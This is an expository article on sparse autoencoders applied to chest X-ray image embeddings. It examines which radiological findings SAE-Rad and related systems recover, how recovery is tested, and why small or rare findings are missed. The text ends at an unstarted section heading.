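# Sparse autoencoders on chest radiographs: which clinical findings they recover and which they miss

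## Chest radiographs, embeddings and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents an internal vector of a larger model using a few entries from a long, learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. Since 2024, several research groups have trained SAEs on models that process chest radiographs and checked whether individual features correspond to findings a radiologist would report, such as a pacemaker, fluid around a lung or a broken rib. Studies repeatedly recover some findings, but they recover small, subtle or rare disease much less often. The cause could be the images, the labels, the image model or the SAE.

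### What a frontal radiograph shows

A frontal chest radiograph records the X-rays that pass through the chest to a detector. Bone, metal and fluid absorb much of the beam and look white, while air lets it through and looks black. The image flattens the chest onto one plane, so a rib, a vessel and a small tumour can overlap. *Chest X-ray Features in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patients in Nigeria* defines a normal radiograph as one in which the heart takes up less than half the width of the chest, the trachea runs down the middle, the lungs are translucent, and the costophrenic angles (the corners where the diaphragm meets the chest wall) are clear.

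Support devices are pacemakers, tubes, drains and central lines that clinicians place in a patient, and most have sharp, bright edges on a radiograph. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. In an upright patient, it sinks and fills the costophrenic angle. The cardiac silhouette is the outline of the heart, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Pulmonary oedema is fluid in the lung tissue, which shows as haze and blurred vessels, usually on both sides.

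Consolidation is an even whitening of the lung that hides the margins of vessels and airway walls, according to the standard glossary that *Bedside Lung Ultrasound During Acute Chest Syndrome in Sickle Cell Disease* applies to radiographs. Atelectasis also whitens the lung, but with loss of volume. An effusion is fluid in the pleural space. A pneumothorax is air in the same space, and often shows only as a thin line at the lung's edge with no vessels beyond it. A nodule is a rounded or irregular opacity up to 3 cm across (the cut-off comes from CT criteria, which *Lung and Pleural Findings of Children with Pulmonary Vein Stenosis* sets out), and anything larger is a mass. A fracture may show only as a faint step in the edge of one rib.

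### Two datasets and fourteen labels

Most of the experiments use two public collections. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. A study is one examination and may contain several images. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital.

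Irvin and colleagues labelled these hundreds of thousands of images with a rule-based program that uses the radiologist's written report rather than the image itself. The program first searches the report for mentions of each finding, using a list of phrases that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It applies the rules for uncertainty before those for negation, because otherwise the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would make that mention negative. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. If the report never mentions a finding, its label is blank.

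The 14 resulting labels are twelve kinds of pathology, "Support Devices" and "No Finding". In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) applied the same program and a second tool, NegBio, to the Boston reports and separately counted the cases where the two tools disagreed.

| Label | Positive studies, MIMIC-CXR | Positive studies, CheXpert |
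|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 75,163 (33.0%) | 16,627 (8.9%) |
| Support Devices | 65,637 (28.8%) | 105,831 (56.4%) |
| Pleural Effusion | 53,188 (23.3%) | 75,696 (40.3%) |
| Lung Opacity | 50,916 (22.3%) | 92,669 (49.4%) |
| Atelectasis | 45,088 (19.8%) | 29,333 (15.6%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 39,094 (17.2%) | 23,002 (12.3%) |
| Edema | 26,455 (11.6%) | 48,905 (26.1%) |
| Pneumonia | 15,769 (6.9%) | 4,576 (2.4%) |
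| Consolidation | 10,487 (4.6%) | 12,730 (6.8%) |
| Pneumothorax | 9,317 (4.1%) | 17,313 (9.2%) |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 7,004 (3.1%) | 9,020 (4.8%) |
| Lung Lesion | 6,129 (2.7%) | 6,856 (3.7%) |
| Fracture | 3,768 (1.7%) | 7,270 (3.9%) |
| Pleural Other | 1,961 (0.9%) | 2,441 (1.3%) |

The CheXpert percentages are out of 187,641 training studies. The MIMIC-CXR percentages are consistent with a total of about 227,800 studies, which is the whole database, although the original table's caption gives 222,750. In MIMIC-CXR, studies with a device are about seventeen times as common as studies with a fracture.

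"Negative" has different meanings in the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR counts. In CheXpert's table, the positive, uncertain and negative studies add up to the full total for every label, so "negative" must include studies whose reports don't mention the finding. MIMIC-CXR counts only studies whose reports explicitly rule it out. This is why CheXpert has 158,042 studies negative for cardiomegaly, while MIMIC-CXR has 15,860.

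To test the labels, Johnson and colleagues compared the mentions the program found in 687 of the Boston reports with a radiologist's reading of the same reports. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged), was 0.97 for pleural effusion and for pneumothorax, 0.90 for fracture and 0.89 for support devices, but only 0.46 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum. Because this test compares the labels with the reports, it cannot detect findings the reports left out. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) points out that chest X-ray reports often omit medical devices or mention them only sparsely.

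The categories are also coarse. "Support Devices" covers both pacemakers and feeding tubes, and "Lung Lesion" does not distinguish nodules from masses. Later label sets for the same images have 26 and then 40 categories (*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, 2025), but much of the SAE work still uses the original 14.

### From pixels to embeddings

An SAE takes as input an embedding, the vector of numbers that an image model computes from the radiograph. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, RAD-DINO, a vision transformer trained on 838,000 chest radiographs without any reports. RAD-DINO divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token,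 which belongs to no patch. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information among all these vectors. By the end, each patch embedding describes its own patch in the context of the others, and the class token summarises the whole image. Each of these vectors has 768 numbers.

If the image spans about 40 cm of the patient, each patch is roughly 1 cm wide. A 1 cm nodule then touches one to four of the 1,369 patches, whereas a large effusion covers hundreds. The class token summarises both in the same 768 numbers.

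Those numbers usually don't each measure one thing, such as effusion or pacemakers, for two reasons. First, the architecture determines the coordinate axes, while training determines the directions that represent concepts, and nothing forces the two to match (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Second, the network has more features to store than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored all five at angles to one another, with some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, works because rare features seldom occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses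 the condition as a chain of inequalities, in which the features active at any moment are far fewer than the neurons, which are far fewer than the features, which are far fewer than the possible patterns of active features.

Nobody has proved that radiology models are in this regime, and there is some evidence that certain medical encoders mix concepts less than the theory suggests. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) read findings from just ten raw coordinates of a CT model, with an AUROC above 0.92 for pleural effusion and of 0.73 for lung nodule. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The study used CT volumes, not radiographs, and reading a finding from ten coordinates does not show that a single coordinate encodes it. Still, the amount of mixing an SAE has to undo probably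 varies from encoder to encoder.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an embedding is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features*, who trained an SAE on RAD-DINO's class tokens, start from the standard form. For an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ features, with $m$ larger than $n$, the encoder computes the activations

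$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}})+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in embedding space. Training minimises, on average over the images,

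$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a weight $\lambda$, so each active feature adds to the penalty. The network could lower this penalty without activating fewer features by shrinking all activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so practitioners either hold the columns at length one or include their length in the penalty.

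A toy case with two dimensions shows what the penalty does. Suppose a pacemaker has the direction $\mathbf{p}=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and an effusion the direction $\mathbf{e}=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. A patient with a pacemaker at strength 2 and an effusion at strength 1 has the embedding

$$\mathbf{x}=2\mathbf{p}+1\mathbf{e}=(1.0,\;2.0)$$

Neither coordinate alone gives the strength of the pacemaker. Another patient, with no effusion and a pacemaker at strength 1.25, has the embedding (1.0, 0.75), which has the same first coordinate. An SAE with encoder rows $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ and zero biases separates the two findings, giving $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}=0.8+1.2=2$ and $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}=-0.6+1.6=1$.

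Training arrives at $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ rather than the raw axes because of patients who have only one of the two findings. For this patient, both pairs of directions rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly, with a penalty of $3\lambda$. But a pacemaker alone at strength 2 gives (1.6, 1.2), for which the penalty is $2.8\lambda$ on the raw axes and $2\lambda$ when $\mathbf{p}$ is in the dictionary.

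Now suppose every patient with a pacemaker also had an effusion, with the two components always in a two-to-one ratio. A single feature along (1, 2) would reconstruct all of their embeddings with an activation of $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$, which is less than the total of 3 for two separate features. The SAE would learn one "pacemaker with effusion" feature, and no choice of $\lambda$ would split it, because an SAE can separate findings only to the extent that they vary separately in the images.

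Superposition occurs when a third finding has to share the same two dimensions. Suppose a fracture has the direction opposite to the midpoint between $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{e}$, about (−0.14, −0.99). In a patient with only a fracture, the pacemaker and effusion rows both give negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero, so only the fracture feature is active. But if the patient who already has the pacemaker and the effusion also has a fracture of strength 1, the activations are 1.29 for the pacemaker, 0.29 for the effusion and 0 for the fracture. The fracture only lowers the other two activations. Interference is much milder with 768 dimensions than with two, though hospital patients tend to have several findings at once.

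The L1 penalty has a side effect, since it pulls every activation towards zero as well as limiting their number, and weak signals suffer most. One remedy is to drop the penalty and fix the number of active features directly. In the TopK version, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) sets out compactly,

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}})$$

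keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k=1$, the first toy patient would keep the pacemaker and lose the effusion. Training usually adds a second loss that revives dead features, the ones that have stopped activating on any input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other activation functions on a language model at the same sparsity, and found that for an equal reconstruction error TopK did less damage to the model's own predictions.

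Two numbers describe how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of features active per input. Explained variance is the share of the variation among embeddings that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

with $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the mean embedding and the sums running over all images. A low L0 and a high explained variance are what one hopes for, but neither number involves a clinical finding. An SAE could reach 98% and still have nothing for fractures, if fractures account for little of the variation.

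### Four senses of "recovered"

When a paper reports that an SAE "recovered" pleural effusion, it may mean any of four things, and each has its own test.

A finding is *encoded* if the embedding contains it in readable form. The usual test is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with labels on the frozen embeddings, without an SAE. Pérez-García and colleagues trained probes on RAD-DINO embeddings for three findings in the CANDID-PTX dataset. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores about the same as the percentage of positive examples. Chest tubes scored 90.8 out of 100, pneumothorax 80.1 and rib fracture 13.4. Fewer than 2% of the examples were positive for rib fracture, so guessing would have scored about 2 at most. RAD-DINO's embeddings therefore hold some information about rib fractures, but the probe's performance was still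 poor, which the researchers attribute to the scarcity of positive examples and the fineness of the finding.

A successful probe does not establish what the embedding holds. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) predicted the MIMIC-CXR labels from notes written during earlier hospital stays, without using any images. For fracture, much of the predictive signal came from words such as "clavicle" and "rib" in those notes. When they matched positive and negative patients on the risk predicted from the notes, ordinary image classifiers became substantially less accurate. Classifiers may therefore rely partly on the kind of patient rather than the visible finding, although Wang and colleagues allow that high-risk cases may just be harder to tell apart.

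A finding is *isolated* if one feature, or a few, track it. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, tested this by correlating every feature's activation with every label across a set of images. A looser test measures how well a few features can replace the embedding. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recover 87.8% of the performance on downstream tasks. A finding can be encoded without being isolated, because a probe may combine small contributions from hundreds of features, none of which tracks the finding closely.

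A finding is *named* if a written description of a feature predicts which new inputs will activate it. The detection score measures this, using a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes a description of the feature from examples that activate it. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to try to pick out the examples that activate the feature from a new, shuffled set.

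Detection scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend heavily on the mix of examples and studies use different metrics. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for SAEs on language models, measures accuracy on ten random examples and four chosen because they activate the feature. If none of the random examples activates it, a judge who always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, balance the two kinds of example where they can and report F1. With equal numbers of each, a judge who always answers "yes" scores 0.67.

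A feature can also fail this test even if it tracks its finding perfectly. Both Bouzid and colleagues and Abdulaal and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions from text, without seeing the images. If the radiologists did not mention the pacemaker, a feature that tracks pacemakers perfectly may be described as something else.

A finding is *causal* if changing the feature changes the model's output in the expected way. Researchers test this by switching the feature off or by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's internal vectors. Ideally, this changes the targeted finding in the output and nothing else. Bouzid and colleagues steered with features that had high detection scores and got mixed results, so an accurate description of a feature does not guarantee that steering with it will work. Paulo and colleagues also found features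 that the usual scores, which are based on inputs, failed to identify, but whose effects on the output they could describe. If steering with an "effusion" direction makes the model write "effusion", that shows the direction affects the text, but not whether a real effusion on a radiograph ever activates it.

Failure in any of these last three senses does not show that the embedding lacks the finding, because these tests use only the features the SAE learned, whereas a probe uses the whole embedding. For example, the SAE that learned only "pacemaker with effusion" might receive the embedding (1.6, 1.2), from an unusual patient with a pacemaker at strength 2 and no effusion. The merged feature activates at 1.79, much as it would for a patient with milder forms of both findings. It does not isolate the pacemaker, the description "pacemaker" would mislead a judge about patients who have only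 an effusion, and steering with it would change both findings. Yet a probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) gives exactly 2 for this patient and 0 for anyone with only an effusion.

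## Report writing from Rad-DINO features

Abdulaal and colleagues began this line of work in October 2024 with SAE-Rad, a system that writes the findings section of a radiology report from the SAE features active on a radiograph. Most report-writing systems at the time fine-tuned a language model with billions of parameters to take image embeddings as input. Abdulaal and colleagues trained only an SAE, with 76 million parameters and an estimated training cost of about three dollars, and used an off-the-shelf language model, which never receives the image, to write the report. The quality of SAE-Rad's reports therefore depends on both the features and how well a language model infers each feature's meaning from old reports.

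### From class token to report

Abdulaal and colleagues trained on 239,931 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR with their reports, and tested on another 3,403. They ran each image through RAD-DINO and kept only the class token, discarding the 1,369 patch embeddings. The SAE can therefore have a feature for a small finding only if the class token contains some information about it.

The SAE has 49,152 features, 64 times the length of the token. It is a gated SAE, a design that separates whether a feature is active from how strongly:

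$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbb{I}\big[W^{\mathrm{gate}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{gate}}>0\big]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{mag}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for features whose gate value is above zero and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An auxiliary loss trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the embedding on their own, which stops the gate from closing on features necessary for the reconstruction.

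Gating can correct the size of strong activations, but it does not recover weak ones. Suppose an embedding contains a single finding at strength $s$, along a direction of length one. An ordinary SAE minimises $(s-h)^2+\lambda h$, which gives $h=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, it encodes a pacemaker at strength 2 as 1.75. A gated SAE can restore this to 2 because the magnitude carries no penalty. Both designs encode a faint finding at strength 0.2 as zero, because the best gate value is also $s-\lambda/2$, which is negative here, so the gate stays shut.

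Abdulaal and colleagues also let the decoder columns take any length and included that length in the penalty. Compared with an ungated SAE of the same size, theirs had fewer active features per image (L0 of 13.6 against 15.7) and explained more variance (84.3% against 81.3%). No feature was dead at the end of training, although the average feature was active on only about 66 of the training images.

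To name a feature, Abdulaal and colleagues took the ten images that activate it most and gave only the reports for those images to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model. They asked it for one common feature, as specific as possible. This can produce a name that doesn't fit all ten reports. In their published example, Claude noted an enlarged heart or cardiac silhouette in eight reports (it then miscounted them as seven) and an abnormal aorta in five. It named the feature as an enlarged heart together with a tortuous, calcified aorta, although the other five reports mention no problem with the aorta. The researchers did not compute detection scores, so it is unknown how many of the 49,152 names would predict activations on new images.

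For a new radiograph, Claude receives the descriptions of the active features, each with an importance score based on its activation, and writes five or six sentences. In a short summary for the forum LessWrong, Abdulaal and colleagues call the result a concatenation of feature descriptions, but the prompt in the full paper also includes up to three of the patient's earlier reports and the indication, the clinician's reason for ordering the X-ray. It also contains a warning that some features may be wrong and an instruction to settle conflicts by importance scores or a majority.

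The researchers measured the effect of this extra text with RadFact, a metric that uses a language model to compare two reports sentence by sentence. Precision is the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, and recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. On 60 test images, adding the indication and earlier reports raised recall from 28.2 to 39.8, while precision fell from 38.8 to 37.3. Much of what SAE-Rad gets right may therefore come from the patient's file, and a finding taken from there can appear in the report without a corresponding feature. One SAE-Rad report mentions the patient's history of melanoma, which Claude can only have taken from text.

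### Features shown and findings missed

The main text shows four features that Abdulaal and colleagues describe as randomly selected: a spine that curves to the right, opacities in both lungs, an effusion on one side, and a pacemaker. The appendix adds seven more:

- deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease
- orthopaedic rods and screws
- a line in the right jugular vein together with sternotomy wires (the wires that close the breastbone after heart surgery)
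- radiographs of women with no reported pathology
- radiographs with black and white inverted
- bowel obstruction
- piercings

Deep brain stimulators and piercings must be rare in this collection, so rarity alone doesn't prevent the SAE from learning a feature, though both are metal and stand out sharply. The feature for a jugular line with sternotomy wires resembles the merged "pacemaker with effusion" feature in the toy case, since patients often have both the line and the wires just after heart surgery. None of the eleven features shown represents a lung nodule, a rib fracture or a pneumothorax, but the dictionary has 49,152 features, so others may represent them.

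The appendix also compares SAE-Rad's reports with the radiologists' reports for seven patients and includes a clinician's notes on the differences. SAE-Rad did well on devices. For one patient, it described the pacemaker with its leads, the artificial aortic valve and the sternotomy wires, and missed nothing the radiologist had reported. For another, it correctly located a catheter in the pulmonary artery and found a stent under the left collarbone, but missed that the stent extended into the brachiocephalic vessels.

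Many of the other misses were comparisons with earlier examinations, such as a slightly larger effusion or a slight increase in vascular congestion. The class token comes from one image, so it can't contain a change over time, and Claude had only the earlier reports for comparison. Two misses were findings the radiologist had ruled out, pneumonia and vascular congestion. The clearest loss of a subtle abnormality was a chronic change in the right posterior ribs. A single case is weak evidence, but this is the kind of finding one would expect to lose.

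For a patient with overinflated lungs, SAE-Rad generated a report stating that small nodules "may be present" but were hard to see. The radiologist had reported no nodules. In their notes, the clinician counted this as an observation that SAE-Rad added, although such a heavily hedged sentence would be hard to prove wrong. Other additions were more convincing. In one example from the main text, SAE-Rad's report included a dialysis catheter that was visible on the image but missing from the radiologist's report.

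### Counterfactual images

Abdulaal and colleagues tested recovery in the causal sense by changing a feature's activation and generating the resulting radiograph. They trained a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, to generate a radiograph from its class token. They then set one feature's activation to 15, decoded the altered activations into a new token, and generated an image from it. They generated a second image with the same feature set to zero. The difference between the two images should show where in the chest the feature lies.

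Abdulaal and colleagues also wanted each change to be reversible. In the main text, they show results for only two features, cardiomegaly and pacemaker, which they chose after looking at the images that most strongly activate various features. They report that both behaved as expected from their names, but they judged this by eye and give no measurements.

This test favours large findings because the diffusion model works at 128 by 128 pixels. If the image spans 40 cm, each pixel covers about 3 mm, so a 1 cm nodule is about three pixels wide and the edge of a small pneumothorax is thinner than one pixel. The generated images could hardly show either, even if the SAE had a perfect feature for it. The diffusion model also learned from MIMIC-CXR which appearances often occur together, so some of what it generates may come from those associations rather than from the feature.

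### Scores on five labels and on the other nine

To score the reports by finding, the researchers used CheXbert, a program that assigns the 14 CheXpert labels to a report. They ran it on both the generated report and the radiologist's, computed an F1 score for each label, and took the plain average, called macro-F1. They published one average for five findings (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and effusion) and another for all 14 labels. They did not publish the individual scores. But the average for the other nine labels follows from the two averages. For SAE-Rad it is

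$$\frac{14\times 34.3-5\times 47.2}{9}=\frac{480.2-236.0}{9}\approx 27.1$$

The same calculation works for the comparison systems. The baseline copies the report of the training image with the nearest class token. CheXagent is a publicly available model trained on 1.1 million scans, and MAIRA-1 and MAIRA-2 are report-writing models from Microsoft that use versions of RAD-DINO.

| System | Macro-F1, five findings | Macro-F1, all 14 labels | Implied average, other nine |
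|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-image baseline | 38.3 | 25.5 | 18.4 |
| CheXagent | 31.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 47.2 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.7 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 36.7 |

SAE-Rad is 3.2 points behind MAIRA-2 on the five findings and 9.6 points behind on the other nine. Abdulaal and colleagues write that SAE-Rad reaches 92.1% of MAIRA-1's performance and 89.9% of MAIRA-2's on the CheXpert scores. They may have averaged several scores to get these figures, because the macro-F1 scores over all 14 labels in their table give 89% and 82%.

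*MAIRA-1* (2023) gives an F1 score for every label, and its scores for the nine labels outside the group of five average 33.6, within rounding of the 33.5 in the table. But the two groups don't separate big findings from small ones, so their averages don't establish that SAE-Rad keeps the big findings and loses the small ones. The nine include fracture, lung lesion and pneumothorax, but also support devices, which are present in 41% of MAIRA-1's test cases, and lung opacity, which is present in 38%. Consolidation, one of the five, is present in only 5%.

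Support devices alone can greatly change the nine-label average. MAIRA-1 scores 84.5 on them and averages 27.2 on the other eight labels. SAE-Rad would average about 20 on those eight if it matched MAIRA-1 on devices, and about 24 if it scored only 50 on devices. Without SAE-Rad's individual scores, we cannot tell how much of the gap between the two models comes from subtle disease.

F1 also depends on how common a finding is. For example, a system might detect 70% of the patients who have a finding and correctly clear 90% of those who don't. If 41% of patients have the finding, as with support devices, the system's F1 is 76. If 2% have it, as with pneumothorax in MAIRA-1's test set, its F1 is 21, because most of the patients it flags don't have the finding. A low F1 on a rare finding can therefore reflect how few patients have it rather than the quality of the features.

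The SAE may not be the cause of the gap. An earlier version of MAIRA-1, with RAD-DINO and a smaller adapter (the network that passes image embeddings to the language model), had a macro-F1 of 43.2 on the five findings and 33.4 on all 14. That implies 28.0 on the other nine, almost the same as SAE-Rad. A larger adapter and some paraphrased training reports raised the score on those nine to 33.5, with no change to the image encoder. *RadJEPA* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 32.0 over all 14 labels for a language model that receives all 1,369 of RAD-DINO's image tokens. SAE-Rad scored higher, at 34.3, but it also had earlier reports to draw on. Reading each finding from the raw class token and again from the SAE's reconstruction of it would settle the matter, but Abdulaal and colleagues did not run that experiment.

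The comparison with MAIRA-2 is loose for other reasons too. Abdulaal and colleagues could not run either MAIRA model, so they copied the published scores, which come from a different selection of test cases. MAIRA-2 also receives the previous image and a lateral view when they exist, while SAE-Rad receives only the frontal image. *MAIRA-2* (2024) reports that removing the lateral view and the note on technique lowered the model's F1 for pleural effusion from 71.4 to 64.7. MAIRA-2 is also no longer the best model available, since its successor MAIRA-X outperforms it on the same dataset, according to *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025).

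On RadFact, which isn't limited to 14 labels, SAE-Rad scored 37.2, about the same as CheXagent (36.9) and well below MAIRA-2 (50.4). The researchers point out that RadFact counts a correct sentence as an error if the radiologist didn't mention the finding, as with the dialysis catheter. This would lower any system's precision.

### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary should be able to represent more specific findings. Abdulaal and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries 32, 64 and 128 times the length of the embedding, each in a sparser and a denser version, and scored the reports with RadFact.

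| Dictionary size | L0 | Explained variance | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 15.1 | 79.2% | 29.5 |
| 64 times | 13.6 | 84.3% | 33.8 |
| 128 times | 12.0 | 90.9% | 32.2 |
| 32 times, denser | 31.8 | 84.7% | 30.2 |
| 64 times, denser | 28.4 | 88.5% | 29.7 |
| 128 times, denser | 26.0 | 93.2% | 29.6 |

The largest dictionary reproduced the embeddings much better than the middle-sized one, but its reports scored no higher. The SAE that explained the most variance, 93.2%, produced some of the lowest-scoring reports. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary's features are too coarse, while a large one's are so fine that the radiologists' reports don't contain enough detail to describe them. For example, a feature for the exact position of a catheter tip would get a vague name if only two of its ten reports mentioned the tip.

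If that is right, the SAE may find details that the naming step then loses, and more features wouldn't help without better descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on scores from only 60 images and an earlier version of the prompts. At about six sentences per report, that is some 350 sentences, so the standard error of a single precision score is roughly 2.5 points. The difference between 33.8 and 32.2 is well within that, and even the increase from 29.5 is uncertain. Comparing detection scores across the three sizes would test more directly whether the names get worse.

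### The reader study

A radiologist reviewed 30 reports, one each from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the nearest-image baseline for ten radiographs, without knowing which system had produced them. The main text describes the reviewer as a specialist radiologist, while the appendix gives the grade as ST3, the third year of specialty training in Britain. The radiologist could keep, edit or delete each of the 165 sentences, and rated how much each error would matter clinically.

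The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's sentences (76%), 52 of CheXagent's (84%) and 35 of the baseline's (80%), or 132 of 165 in total. Errors with significant clinical impact occurred in three of SAE-Rad's sentences, eight of CheXagent's and five of the baseline's. Abdulaal and colleagues stress that SAE-Rad's rate of significant errors was about half that of the others, but this comparison is based on only 16 sentences with such errors, from ten patients and one reader.

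A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 reports from *MAIRA-2* in a similar way accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged, while SAE-Rad's reader accepted about 14 of 59. The patients and readers differed, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but SAE-Rad's reports were not ready to use as drafts. Most of SAE-Rad's errors (31 of 45) had no clinical impact. The researchers did not break the errors down by finding, so it is unclear whether the reader had to correct small lesions more often than effusions.

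### How faithful the reports are to the encoder

Abdulaal and colleagues argue that an ordinary report-writing model may produce text that doesn't reflect what its image encoder computed, and that SAE-Rad is "verifiably faithful" because it decomposes the encoder's own output. This argument has some merit, because one can list the dozen or so features behind a report, look at the images that activate each one most, and trace a doubtful sentence back to a feature. A fine-tuned language model offers no equally direct way to check a report.

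The SAE reproduces only 84.3% of the variance in the class tokens, and the report writer never receives the rest. Whether this matters depends on what the missing 15.7% contains. A finding that is present in a fraction $p$ of images and shifts the embedding by a distance $a$ contributes $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance. Fractures are labelled in 1.7% of studies. If they shifted the embedding by a tenth of the typical distance between an image and the average image, they would account for less than 0.02% of the variance, so the missing 15.7% could include hundreds of such findings.

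Later work suggests that the information an SAE leaves out can matter. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, trained SAEs on the internal vectors of three report-writing models. When they blended the SAE's edited reconstruction into those vectors, report quality fell sharply once the reconstruction made up a quarter of the blend, so they had to keep the original vector and add only the change produced by their edits. Their SAEs sit inside language models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to RAD-DINO. Abdulaal and colleagues took a similar precaution with their counterfactual images, correcting for the SAE's reconstruction error before generating them. They made no such correction for their written reports.

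The feature names are a larger problem, because they depend on what radiologists chose to write. One sample feature in the report-writing prompt, with the highest possible importance score, is described as "the absence of pneumothorax". Radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax" about lungs that look normal, so a feature for clear lungs or some other trait of healthy patients could easily end up with that name. The report would then make a specific claim that the feature doesn't support, even though the SAE represented the token correctly.

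Each name is also based on only the ten images that activate the feature most strongly, while the average feature is active on dozens of training images. If a feature activates strongly on large effusions and weakly on any haze at the base of the lung, a name that fits the top ten images will be wrong for many of the others.

In SAE-Rad's final step, Claude combines the names of the active features with the patient's earlier reports, and may drop or soften whatever seems inconsistent. To verify a sentence, a reader has to check that a feature was active, that its name is accurate, and that Claude didn't take the statement from somewhere else. SAE-Rad makes it easy to check whether a feature was active. Abdulaal and colleagues did not systematically test whether the names are accurate, and it is difficult to rule out another source whenever earlier reports are in the prompt.

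### Later work

Other groups have since used SAEs for different purposes. In 2025, Bouzid and colleagues used them to look for features inside MAIRA-2 itself, and *CXR-LanIC* (2025) used them to explain a classifier's diagnoses rather than to write reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* applied SAEs to 909,873 CT and MRI slices, nearly four times as many images as SAE-Rad had. Its best SAE explained about 94% of the variance in the embeddings.

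Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose which features to edit without naming them. They switched off candidate features one at a time, had the model write reports for 100 validation cases, and counted the clinical errors with GREEN, a metric based on a language model. They marked a feature for suppression if switching it off reduced the errors, and for amplification if it increased them. Applying these edits to the report-writing model LLaVA-Rad raised its GREEN score from 28.5 to 31.4 on MIMIC-CXR, and the other two models also improved. The features worth amplifying overlapped strongly between the three models, but those worth suppressing were mostly specific to each. Because the method selects features by their effect on errors such as false findings or wrong locations, a feature can improve the reports without corresponding to any one finding.

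## Matching features to labels in MedCLIP

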